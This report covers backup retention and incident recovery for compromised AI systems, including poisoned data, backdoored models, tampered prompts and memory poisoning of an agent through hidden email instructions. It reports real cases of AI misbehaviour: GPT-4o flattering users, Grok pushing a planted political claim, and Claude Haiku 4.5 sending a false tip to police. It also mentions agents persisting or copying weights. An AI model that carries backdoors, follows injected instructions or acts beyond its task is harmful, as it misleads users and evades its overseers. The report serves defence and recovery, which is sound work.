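*LLMTailor* (2026) also puts a checkpoint at seven or more times the size of the 16-bit model, and warns that leaving out the running averages can make training unstable when it resumes. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression cut checkpoints by more than half, which would bring this one below 490 GB if the method worked equally well at that size.

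Most operators don't need the larger file. They need only the weights to run a finished model, and the payments firm can repeat its short fine-tuning from the base model and the saved data. A company that trains a model for months needs full checkpoints, or it would have to start over after finding poisoned data.

Such a company already saves checkpoints because machines fail often. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Their system, TierCheck, keeps frequent small updates in the memory of the training computers and deletes them once a complete checkpoint is safe in remote storage. This works well for crashes, after which engineers want the newest copy. But the newest copy is the most likely to be bad after poisoning, so the company also has to keep some full checkpoints long term. Keeping one a week from a 12-week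 training run would take about 12 TB for the 70-billion-parameter model.

The system prompt is by far the cheapest asset in the table to keep. The firm could store every version it ever uses for less than it costs to store one model.

### Working out how long to keep copies

Suppose an attacker adds a false refund policy, like the one in the retailer's index, to the payments firm's chatbot on day 0, and the firm finds it on day 120. If the firm keeps daily copies for 30 days, the oldest copy is from about day 90, so every copy contains the false policy.

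The firm could also take a copy every 30 days and keep each one for a year. If these copies fell on days −20, 10, 40, 70 and 100, the newest clean one would be from day −20, and the firm would lose 140 days of edits by restoring it. The exact loss depends on when the copies are taken relative to the attack. It would be 120 days if a copy was taken just before the attack, but almost 150 if one was taken just after, because the firm would have to restore the previous copy.

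If a firm makes a copy every I days and an attack goes unnoticed for D days, the newest clean copy is between D and D + I days old. The firm can be sure of having a clean copy only if it keeps each copy for at least D + I days.

| Schedule | Copies held | Age of newest clean copy on day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily for 30 days | 30 | None is clean |
| The same, plus monthly for a year | About 42 | 120 to 150 days |
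| The same, plus weekly for six months | About 68 | 120 to 127 days |
| Daily for a year | 365 | 120 to 121 days |

Adding 26 weekly copies cuts the worst-case loss by 23 days. Keeping daily copies for a whole year instead adds nearly 300 more copies and saves at most another six days. No schedule brings the loss below 120 days, because every copy made in the last 120 days contains the false policy.

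Staff can recover much of that work from a log of changes. If they make ten edits a day, the firm has about 1,400 to reconsider after restoring the copy from day −20. If the log shows who made each edit, when, and the text before and after, staff can reapply the edits they trust and leave out the false policy. ETSI recommends that developers keep such a log for system prompts and other settings that affect how a system works. The people who can edit the prompts shouldn't be able to edit the log, or an attacker who takes over one of their accounts could erase the evidence.

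Logs are less useful for restoring weights, because training blends the effects of many examples. An engineer can't undo one bad example the way they could undo an edit to a help page.

### How long do attackers go unnoticed?

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the security company's investigations in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Daily copies kept for 30 days would therefore include a clean one in more than half of these cases.

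The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. That is almost the same as in the refund example, so the firm would need its monthly copies. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, malware that gives attackers hidden access to network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. The firm would have to keep monthly copies for 423 days, or about 14 months, to be sure of a clean one in an average case of this kind, so a one-year limit would be too short.

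Logs have to be kept as long as the backup copies. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations that keep logs for the usual 90 days cannot see how a long intrusion began. In the refund example, the firm would have lost its record of day 0 on day 90, a month before anyone looked for it. It would still have the clean copy from day −20 but might not be able to tell that the copy predated the attack.

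Mandiant's figures describe intrusions into ordinary computer networks and shouldn't be read as estimates for poisoned models. An attacker who has poisoned a model may never need to touch it again, and so may not leave the new traces that an intruder leaves by continuing to use a network. Retention rules based on age also don't help if the backdoor was already in the open base model, since every fraud model built from it is then suspect. The firm should therefore also keep the last approved version built from a different base model, however old it is.

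### Copies an attacker can't delete

According to Mandiant, ransomware groups now look for backups and destroy them so that victims have to choose between paying and rebuilding. Kutscher recommends immutable storage, where nobody can change or delete data until a set date, and a backup system that is separate from the company's main login system. With that separation, an attacker who takes over an administrator's ordinary account can't use it to reach the backups.

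In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested backups of an agent's memory, instructions and settings. They saved a copy of the files, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and tried to restore them. In some runs the agent's own account could reach the backups, and in others a separate account protected them. Both arrangements allowed recovery from simple corruption. When the attack also targeted the backups, only the protected ones survived. In a further test, protected backups restored the original files exactly after each of the eight attacks.

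Each successful restore in the main test also erased the legitimate change, because the agent had made it after the backup. In 236 normal sessions, agents changed an average of 0.15 to 2.09 files, depending on the type of work, so some agents would lose much more than others. Chen and colleagues also told the system which copy to restore, and they regard choosing a trustworthy copy as an unsolved problem.

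Two other defences in the same study were less satisfactory. Locking the agent's memory file blocked all six ways of tampering with it but also prevented the agent from saving legitimate notes. A program that watched for changed files caught 52 of 55 attacks but raised an alarm in 32 of 60 normal sessions. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, which would lengthen the dwell time and make old copies more useful.

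The inventory and the AIBOMs belong in protected storage too. If an attacker deletes them, the firm may still have hundreds of intact files but no record of which ones form a working system. Mandiant gives similar advice about backup catalogues, the indexes that show what each backup contains.

### Models that keep learning

Some models learn from new data every day. If the fraud model updated itself each night from the previous day's payments, every version after a poisoned batch could carry its effects. Going back 140 days would also discard everything the model had learned about newer kinds of fraud.

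The firm can limit that loss by saving the training batches as well as regular snapshots of the model. It could then restore a snapshot from before the attack and retrain it on the later batches except the poisoned one. This takes more storage and works only if somebody can identify the bad batch. The retrained model may also differ from the one it replaces, so it needs acceptance tests like any new version. ETSI requires organisations to repeat their data checks when they revise a model through continuous learning, which gives them a chance to stop a bad batch before it reaches the model.

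### Duties to delete personal data

UK and EU law require organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and, in some circumstances, to erase it when a person asks. These rules conflict with long retention, particularly with immutable storage, where nobody can remove one person's record from a locked copy.

The firm can reduce the conflict by setting different retention limits for different assets. Prompts, templates, settings and help pages rarely contain personal data, so the firm can keep them for years. Payment histories and chat logs need a shorter limit. For chatbots, Sotiropoulos suggests software that deletes data automatically when its retention period ends, with regular audits to confirm that the deletion worked. Those audits should include the backups.

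Restoring an old copy can also bring back data the firm has erased. If a merchant asks for erasure on day 60 and the firm later restores the copy from day −20, the merchant's record returns. The firm can prevent this by keeping a separate list of erasure requests, with only an identifier for each person, and erasing those records again before the restored system goes back into service.

The firm can also use encryption to delete data from locked copies. It encrypts each customer's records with a different key and destroys the key when it has to erase the records, which makes every copy unreadable. It must then make sure no backup of the key survives. Neither method removes what a model learned from the records during training.

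### When a provider retires a hosted model

The chatbot's restore points depend on the provider still offering the same model version, so keeping copies for a year is of limited use if the provider retires versions after nine months.

ETSI recommends that organisations make sure their contracts with cloud providers support the standard's requirements, which include a tested recovery plan. For a hosted model, the payments firm could ask for:

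- a minimum period of notice before the provider retires a version, during which the old and new versions are both available;
- a promise not to change a model while keeping the same version name;
- the same terms for the embedding model;
- the right to export its own prompts, settings and fine-tuning examples.

A small customer may have to accept standard terms, but it can compare providers on these points before choosing one. Even a good contract doesn't help much if the provider goes out of business, so the firm can be sure of running a model in two years only if it holds the weights.

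When the firm receives notice that a model version will be retired, it should save that version's answers to its acceptance tests and run the same tests on the replacement. It will probably have to change the system prompt, because wording that worked on one model may not work on another. Once the replacement passes with the new prompt, the firm records the two together as a restore point before the old version becomes unavailable. If the firm had fine-tuned the old model, it also needs the training examples to fine-tune the replacement, because it can't transfer the old fine-tuning to a different model.

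### What recovery exercises have tested

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* consists of two exercises that the US cybersecurity agency held with companies, federal agencies and international participants, who talked through invented incidents without touching live systems. CISA wanted to learn what information the participants could share and how government and companies should work together, and planned to use the lessons in a guide to collaboration on AI incidents. Its aims didn't include showing that anyone could restore a model. *Thoughts*, a commentary on one of the exercises, praised it but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem and that organisers should ask which specific facts each party lacks.

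*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction to bring back an old prompt. Chen and colleagues came closer to that in an experiment that restored real files and checked that they worked, but it covered only one agent's files and a restore point already known to be good.

For factories, *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) recommends a more demanding exercise, which is to restore one limited production task, rather than a single server or database, after a specified attack. Participants have to work out what the task depends on, choose restore points, rebuild user accounts and decide whether it is safe to start production.

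The payments firm could run a similar exercise with its chatbot. The team would have four hours to get the chatbot answering refund questions correctly on a separate test system. The organisers would tell the team only that someone altered the index during the past six months and also controls an administrator's account. They would then record how long the team takes to choose a copy to restore, which parts are missing and how many days of edits it loses. If the exercise shows that the newest clean index needs an embedding model nobody saved, the firm can fix the problem while its real chatbot is still working.

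## What are the steps of recovery once a compromise is found?

Recovery starts while the security team still knows very little. When a merchant reports that the payments firm's chatbot is sending people to a strange website, for example, the team has to decide within minutes whether to switch the chatbot off, what to save and which copy to restore. Current guidance supports a sequence of about ten steps, which overlap in practice, though each relies on those before it.

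| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Contain the system and switch to a fallback | The harm continues until the system stops, and a fallback gives the team time |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Later steps overwrite the prompts, logs and memory that show what happened |
| 3. Use the inventory to find everything affected | Repairing one part achieves little if the attacker still controls another |
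| 4. Date the compromise | Without a date, nobody can tell which copies are likely to be clean |
| 5. Choose a restore point from before that date | A later copy would bring the attack back |
| 6. Rebuild on clean infrastructure | An attacker who still controls the server can alter the restored files |
| 7. Replace credentials | Malware on the old server could steal the new keys too |
| 8. Test the whole system | The restored parts may not match, or may have faults of their own |
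| 9. Return to service in stages | Faults that the tests missed then reach only a few users |
| 10. Watch for recurrence | The attacker may come back, or the team may have got the date wrong |

As an exception to step 7, if the team knows an attacker is using a particular account or key, the team should disable it immediately and issue the replacement later.

### Where the guides differ

Most of these steps appear in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), general guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tells organisations to look for the attacker on other likely targets as well as the known victims, check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and fix the root cause before a restored system goes live. The guidance covers cyberattacks of every kind, and NIST has not yet adapted it to AI. At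 a workshop in May 2026, Nelson was still asking which incidents would justify new guidance, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the update as future work.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) fills part of the gap by applying NIST's approach to prompts, retrieval indexes and agents. CISA's January 2025 AI playbook explains how companies and government should share information about attacks on AI systems. It helps a firm decide whom to tell but doesn't explain how to restore a model.

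The newest guide is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). NIST's bulletins now use "super intelligence" where its slides from May used "AI". The guide is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers significant actions that agents take without instruction, and expressly excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's prompt injection or a planted backdoor. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) takes its working definition of an attack on AI from CISA's playbook. That definition, by contrast, would cover both a tampered prompt and a poisoned model.

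The guides also disagree about whether to contain the system or save the evidence first. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection before shutdown, although they want organisations to be able to stop an agent quickly. NIST's general guidance leaves the choice to the organisation, which has to weigh a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation.

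Some containment measures destroy evidence. For a chatbot with memory, the coalition's measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which could erase the attacker's messages. But if the team copies the files first, the chatbot can continue to mislead customers in the meantime. A team can avoid most of this conflict by cutting connections instead of deleting data. Redirecting customers away from the chatbot and isolating the server without turning it off stops the harm and preserves the prompt, logs and memory.

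The coalition suggests different first measures for different kinds of system:

| System | Suggested containment |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | Check inputs, filter content, reduce the randomness of answers |
| Model with memory | Isolate sessions, reset memory, purge conversation history |
| Model with a retrieval index | Quarantine the data source, check retrieved passages |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten permissions |

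Which of these measures help depends on the attack as well as the system. For example, reducing randomness would not counteract a malicious system prompt, and might make the model follow it more consistently.

Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that teams may suspend an entire system unnecessarily when they can't see which part is at fault. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) advises preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan should also name the person authorized to take the system offline. In the coalition's sample, the incident commander makes that decision after consulting the lawyers, and the engineers carry it out.

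### Restoring a tampered prompt within an hour

At 10:05 a.m., a merchant tells the payments firm that its chatbot asked for bank details on an unfamiliar website. By 10:10 the engineer on duty has replaced the chatbot with scripted replies and a phone number, a fallback that Sotiropoulos recommends. The engineer then isolates the old server and copies the prompt, settings, index and conversation logs to protected storage. The logs have to contain the chatbot's actual answers, because the model may answer the same questions differently the next time.

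At 10:20 the team compares hashes. The live system prompt doesn't match the one in the AIBOM, but the index, the prompt template and the settings do. The change log shows that somebody edited the prompt at 8:42 from the account of a developer who is on holiday. The team disables that account. According to the inventory, the account could also edit the index, so the team checks the index's change log and finds no unexpected edits.

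The previous night's restore point predates the change. Engineers deploy it on a new server and replace the keys to the hosted model and the merchant database, since the old server held those keys. They run the chatbot's acceptance tests and add the merchant's original question. At 10:50 the new server starts handling one conversation in twenty, and at 11:00 it handles all of them.

At that point, nobody knows how the attacker got the developer's password. A strict reading of NIST's advice to fix root causes first would keep the chatbot offline. The firm instead blocks all prompt edits until the investigation ends, which closes this route in the meantime. NIST suggests deciding in advance how long such a workaround may last, for example a few hours or two weeks, so that it doesn't become permanent.

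The recovery was quick because the prompt is a short text with a hash and a reliable change log. Without the log, the team would have known only that the change came after the last clean nightly copy.

The team still has to check the saved conversations from the 88 minutes between the edit and the shutdown. It searches them for the malicious link and phones every merchant who received it. If it uses a language model to search the logs, it should run that model in isolation, because the logs may contain instructions from the attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI-based forensic tools can become targets.

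### Bringing back an older fraud model

The second case takes much longer. On 5 October, an analyst at the payments firm notices that several stolen cards passed the fraud check on payments with the same odd reference code. The analyst adds the code to a test payment that had scored 91 out of 100 for risk. The score falls to 3 because version 4.2 of the fraud model has a backdoor.

The firm stops using the model the same day and has staff review payments by hand. It handles 200,000 payments a day, and 20 reviewers can check about 150 each, or 1.5% of the total (3,000 payments). Simple rules therefore have to pick out the riskiest ones, such as large payments to new merchants. The rest go through under a temporary spending limit. The firm can't rely on this fallback for long because it will miss some fraud that a sound model would catch, but it gives the firm time to test a model before restoring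 it.

Engineers then look at the three versions they have kept:

| Version | Training data up to | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | December 2025 | 26 January 2026 |
| 4.1 | March 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
| 4.2 | May 2026 | 12 June 2026 |

The data's change log shows that on 14 March somebody relabelled 300 fraudulent payments, all with the same reference code, as legitimate. The firm trained version 4.1 on those records too, so going back one version would restore the backdoor. The relevant date for recovery is when the attacker changed the data, three months before the firm approved version 4.2.

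The attacker may have had access before the first visible change. Sign-in records show that the account behind the relabelling was first used from an unknown address on 2 February. Version 4.0 predates that, and its hash still matches the one recorded in January, so it remains the best candidate to restore. If the records had shown such a sign-in in December, the team would have had to suspect version 4.0 too.

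If the team has many copies, it can use binary search to find when a known change happened. Suppose it has 120 daily copies of a retrieval index, the first clean and the last containing a false policy. It checks the middle copy for the policy, narrows the search to the half in which the change must have happened, and repeats. Seven checks are enough, because they can distinguish up to 128 possible dates. The method assumes that the false policy stayed in the index once it appeared, so an attacker who removed and reinserted it could mislead the search.

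The firm loads version 4.0 on new servers, along with the threshold and data-preparation code that go with it. It then rebuilds the machine where the attacker changed the labels. NIST says it may be necessary to replace the hardware too if the intruder is especially sophisticated and some of their methods remain unknown.

Testing takes three days. The engineers can't use the current payment history as it stands, because the attacker's false labels would make correct answers look like mistakes. They use a protected copy from December and a sample of recent payments that reviewers have relabelled. In this invented case, version 4.0 catches 81% of fraud, compared with 88% for version 4.2 on payments without the trigger. Most of the difference comes from a scam that began in the spring, so the firm adds a separate rule for it.

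Version 4.0 first scores live payments without affecting them, while reviewers compare its scores with their own decisions. It then handles 10% of payments, or 20,000 a day. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 20 of those will be frauds. Because of chance variation, a model that catches 81% of fraud on average would usually catch between 13 and 19 of them. Cardholders may also take weeks to report a fraud. A day at 10% can therefore reveal a crash or a badly wrong threshold, but not a modest fall in detection.

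After the full return, the firm keeps version 4.2 on an isolated machine and has it score a copy of the incoming payments. If version 4.0 scores a payment as risky and version 4.2 scores it as safe, the payment may contain the trigger or a second, undiscovered one. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) similarly suggests monitoring a system's inputs and outputs for hostile inputs and unusual behaviour. The firm should also decide in advance what would end the recovery, such as 60 days without a suspicious difference between the two versions' scores.

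### Two real reversals

Companies also have to reverse changes when no one has attacked them. Brennen reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The incidents came from media reports, which may miss attacks that victims kept quiet, but the figure suggests that companies will use their rollback procedures mostly for accidents.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the account OpenAI published that May, it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes endorsing anger or impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours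 because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The prompt change served as containment while OpenAI prepared the slower rollback. OpenAI knew exactly when the change had happened and had no reason to suspect the previous version, advantages that a victim of poisoning would often lack. It still needed about four days from the full release to finish the rollback. The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A team that restores the old version after such a failure should add the missing test before its next release.

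According to xAI, somebody circumvented its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change affected the version that answers posts on the social network X and told it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

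xAI's statement didn't identify the person or say when the company had restored the prompt, so it can't be used to measure how long recovery took. The promised measures dealt mostly with how the change had happened. The company had already had a warning, because in February an employee had changed Grok's prompt without approval, and xAI had reversed that change too.

### What a rollback does not fix

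The first limit of a rollback is that it doesn't remove the access that allowed the bad change, as the two Grok incidents show. Restoring the prompt in February removed the bad text, but somebody could still change the prompt again without review. The payments firm has the same problem if it restores version 4.0 but still lets anyone with a stolen password change the labels. The attacker can then relabel the data again before the firm trains version 4.3.

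Restoring an old version can bring back its flaws. LiteLLM 1.82.6, for example, was free of the March malware but had a security flaw of its own. Old instructions can also return. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a software update that had brought outdated instructions back into use. A firm should list the fixes it has made since the restore point and reapply them. It should run the acceptance tests afterwards, because each fix changes the restored system.

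A rollback can't retrieve stolen data. If the attacker copied merchants' records, the firm may have to tell regulators before it has finished the recovery. EU data protection law generally gives it 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after learning of it. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm has to send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

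An attacker who steals the fraud model's weights can privately test payments on the copy until one gets a low score. If the firm restores the same model, that payment will probably pass the real check too. Changing passwords doesn't prevent this, so the firm may have to replace the model even if nobody has tampered with it.

The bad model's errors may also have spread to other models. Suppose the firm used version 4.2 to label payments for a smaller model that screens new merchants. The smaller model could have learned some of the same errors, so the firm should search its AIBOMs for models trained on version 4.2's output as well as those derived from it. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that user inputs may end up in future training data, so the firm also needs to keep the attacker's messages to the chatbot out of its next training set.

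Finally, the firm needs to review the decisions the compromised system has already made. Version 4.2 scored payments for almost four months, from June to October. The firm can rescore them with version 4.0 and investigate those that now look suspicious. It may recover some of the money and can unblock customers whom the model wrongly rejected, but it has to handle each case separately.

### Recovering an agent and its memory

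Agents make recovery harder because they write their own records and act outside the system. Suppose the payments firm's invoice-checking agent reads an email with a hidden instruction and saves the note "Supplier X is verified; skip the bank-detail check." Over the next two weeks it approves nine invoices from that supplier, then saves a second note saying the supplier is reliable. Deleting the first note doesn't remove the second, which has no other basis.

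In the coalition's published playbook for attacks of this kind, the team isolates the agent's session and suspends access to the suspect part of its memory. The team saves a snapshot, along with the logs and the messages suspected to be the attacker's. Analysts compare the suspect entries with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel those they judge malicious. If the attack has affected how the agent plans its work, the team retrains the agent or resets its state.

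To find the second note, the firm needs to know where each note came from. The agent's software could record the time, the session and the documents or earlier notes behind every entry. The team could then trace which notes came from the malicious email, directly or through other notes, just as it traces dependencies on a bad library. Without such records, restoring the whole memory from before the email is safer than removing individual notes, though the agent also loses everything legitimate it learned afterwards.

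The team has to stop the agent completely before restoring its memory, because a running agent may save the bad notes again. The team also has to look for anything the agent created, such as scheduled tasks, access keys or other agents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mapping in advance how an agent could keep itself running or copy a model's weights.

A restored agent can also repeat work it has already done. If the firm restores the agent's memory to its state on 1 September, the agent will have no record of the 40 invoices it approved after that date and may send them for payment again. Before restarting the agent, the firm should compare the restored memory with its bank records and mark those invoices as paid.

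Actions outside the system need their own remedies:

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a false invoice | Ask the bank to recall the payment | The recipient may have moved the money |
| Sent a misleading email | Send a correction | The reader may have acted on it |
| Gave somebody access to files | Withdraw the access | The person may have copied the files |
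| Deleted a record | Restore it from a backup | Changes since the backup are lost |
| Changed a program | Reverse the change | Customers may already have the new version |

The team can only correct the actions it can find. NIST's draft profile recommends logging an AI system's network traffic separately from other traffic, which makes it easier to tell whether a person or the AI caused an event. If an agent uses an employee's account and its log entries look the same as the employee's, the team may have to go through months of activity by hand.

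A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows how long a model's actions outside an organisation can go unnoticed. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, with no attacker involved. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not have withdrawn the tip. Anthropic had to find out that the model had sent it and tell the police. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report such incidents, since outsiders may notice them first.

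If an agent acts wrongly without an attacker's involvement, there may be no earlier good state to restore, because the same model with the same permissions could do it again. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore focus their recovery practice on verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. For example, the invoice agent could be allowed to recommend payments, with a person approving each one.

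## What can be done when no clean copy of the model exists?

Sotiropoulos accepts that an operator may have no known good state to restore and may have to train a new model. Backups still speed up this work. Engineers can reuse the saved data and settings, and confirm that a test triggers the backdoor in the old model before they run it on the new one.

The payments firm could return to version 4.0 of its fraud model only because the attacker arrived after the firm had trained it. If the attacker had been altering payment records since autumn 2025, all three saved versions would be suspect, because even version 4.0 was trained on data up to December 2025. The firm would then have four options while its reviewers and temporary rules kept payments moving.

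| Option | Likely time | Main cost | Strength of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | Weeks | Integration and testing | Depends on how the new supplier trained its model |
| Retrain on data from before the attack | Days | Loss of recent data | Strong if the firm has dated the attack correctly |
| Find the poison, remove it and retrain | Days to weeks | The investigation | Strong if the firm finds nearly all of the poison |
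| Repair the existing weights | Hours to days | Expert time | Weak, because a backdoor may survive unnoticed |

### Replacing the model

A replacement model helps only if it doesn't share the source of the backdoor. If the firm starts from a different open model but trains it on the same altered payment records, the new fraud model will probably learn the same backdoor. If the backdoor came from the open model, cleaning the payment records won't help, and the firm needs to start from a different one.

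The firm could avoid both problems by buying a fraud-scoring service, but it would then depend on training data it can't inspect. For the support chatbot, replacement is the only one of the four options available, because the provider holds the weights.

### Tracing poison through records

The easiest way to find poisoned data is to look up where it came from. For public training data, this depends on having the record of source and collection time that ETSI recommends in provision 5.2.4-2.1.

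Suppose a website's operator reports that an attacker altered its pages between 3 and 9 May. A developer who recorded the address and collection date of each page can pick out the ones it collected from that site that week. A developer who recorded only the addresses has to discard or inspect everything from the site, and one who recorded neither can't tell whether the attack reached its model.

An organisation needs to keep a separate history of its private data, such as a change log. The payments firm used its change log to find the 300 relabelled records, and without it would have known only the trigger.

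### Working back from one bad output

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed that an investigator could trace a single bad output to the training examples responsible. The influence function, an existing method, estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. It struggles with poisoning because an attack usually needs many examples, each with a small effect. In the researchers' tests, its precision and recall were below 69% on a small image dataset, and it had not finished on a larger one after 15 days on four graphics processors.

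Their own method looks for groups of examples:

1. For each training example, the software estimates how the model's weights would change if the model unlearned that example.
2. It sorts the examples into two groups with similar effects.
3. It makes a copy of the model forget one group, then gives the copy the input that caused the bad output. If the attack works at least as well as before, that group is innocent and the software sets it aside.
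4. It repeats the process on the remaining examples until it can't set any more aside.

The researchers tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering image recognition and malware detection, with 1,000 bad outputs for each. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified as the cause were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A search took about two minutes for a set of 762 face photographs and three and a half hours for one of 2.6 million. Four tricks designed to evade the method lowered its accuracy by less than four percentage points.

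The examples it missed seem to have contributed little. In one attack, a pair of glasses made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer. The researchers repeated the attack without the poisoned photographs that their method had missed, and its success rate fell by 0.08%. When they instead left out the same number at random, it fell by 1.02%. The test doesn't show whether the missed photographs would be harmless on their own, which a firm needs to know before it retrains on data that may still contain them.

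The method needs the exact input that set off the attack and the complete training data. The payments firm has both for its own fine-tuning, but it doesn't have the data used to train the open base model. If two attackers had planted separate backdoors, the search would find only the examples that caused the output under investigation. In the tests where attackers changed labels, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data by default, a far larger share than 300 records in a history of many millions. The published accuracy may not hold for such a small share.

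*Delta-Influence* (2024) again uses influence functions to find and unlearn poison. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends tracing to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Its method, FLForensics, identifies the participants responsible for the poisoning.

Language models are harder because of the amount of data. For a model trained on its text once, running all that text through the finished model takes about a third of the computation used in training. A shortcut may be possible because poisoned language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, a tendency that Microsoft's backdoor scanner exploits. An investigator could extract those examples from the model and search the training data for the same text. This would work only if the model reproduced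 enough of the poisoned text and the developer had kept a searchable copy of the data.

### Retraining with some poison left in

Retraining removes the influence of only those examples that engineers leave out. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that when 1% of the training data had been manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not undo the harm. In a set of 50,000 examples, engineers would be removing 400 of the 500 manipulated ones and still have a faulty model.

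Retraining is the standard against which researchers judge other ways of making a model forget. But Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if unidentified poison remains in the training data and puts the backdoor into the new model.

The payments firm should therefore remove more records than it can prove are poisoned. It could drop every record the compromised account touched, and perhaps every record anyone edited while the attacker had access. Leaving 100 poisoned records in the data might bring back the backdoor. Losing 10,000 legitimate payments would hardly affect a model trained on millions, but the firm has to be more careful about removing records if the suspect ones include most of its examples of a rare kind of fraud.

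### Sharded training

A developer can prepare in advance so that later retraining takes less computation. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a sub-model on each one independently. The sub-models then vote on every answer. If a bad example turns up, the developer retrains only the sub-model that learned from it.

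Suppose there are 20 shards and 10 poisoned examples spread at random. The chance that one poisoned example misses a particular shard is 19/20, or 0.95. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so each shard has about a 40% chance of containing poison. The average number of affected shards is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.95^10) ≈ 8.

The developer retrains about eight sub-models instead of 20, which takes roughly 40% of the work. The saving disappears quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. With 60, about 19 shards are affected on average, and with 300, as with the payments firm's relabelled records, the developer should expect to retrain all 20. Bourtoule and colleagues also found in their experiments that sharding stopped saving time once there were about three examples to remove per shard.

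The firm would do better to assign records to shards by data supplier instead of at random, because one bad supplier would then affect only one shard. But each sub-model would learn from only one supplier's customers and might judge other payments badly.

Slicing saves further time within a shard. The developer adds the shard's data in stages and saves the weights before each stage. If the poison arrived in the March stage, retraining can resume from the weights saved just before it. When the developer removes a single example from a random position, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average, because the sub-model still has to repeat all the later stages. Slicing also takes storage, since 20 shards of 50 slices each require 1,000 sets of saved weights.

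Bourtoule and colleagues tested that arrangement on three tasks:

| Task | Examples removed | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shoppers by their purchases | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 percentage points |

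The last task lost the most accuracy because each sub-model saw too few examples of each category. An answer there counts as correct if the right category is among the model's top five. In a separate test with 100 categories and only ten shards, every sub-model started from an already trained model, and the loss by the same measure was much smaller, at less than one percentage point. The payments firm also starts from a trained model, so its loss might be small too, but every sub-model would inherit any backdoor in that starting model.

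The researchers designed SISA to honour people's requests to delete their data and did not test it against poisoning. Voting might also give some protection, since 12 clean sub-models could outvote eight poisoned ones. The method suits large language models poorly because each sub-model would learn from a twentieth of the text, and all 20 would have to run for every answer. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses SISA to remove whole categories from image classifiers.

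### Unlearning without retraining

Machine unlearning tries to produce the model that training without certain examples would have produced. Retraining and SISA do this exactly. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, which is faster but doesn't guarantee the result.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods under generous conditions. The researchers gave each method an exact list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether a review was positive. In the main tests, 1.5% of the examples were poisoned.

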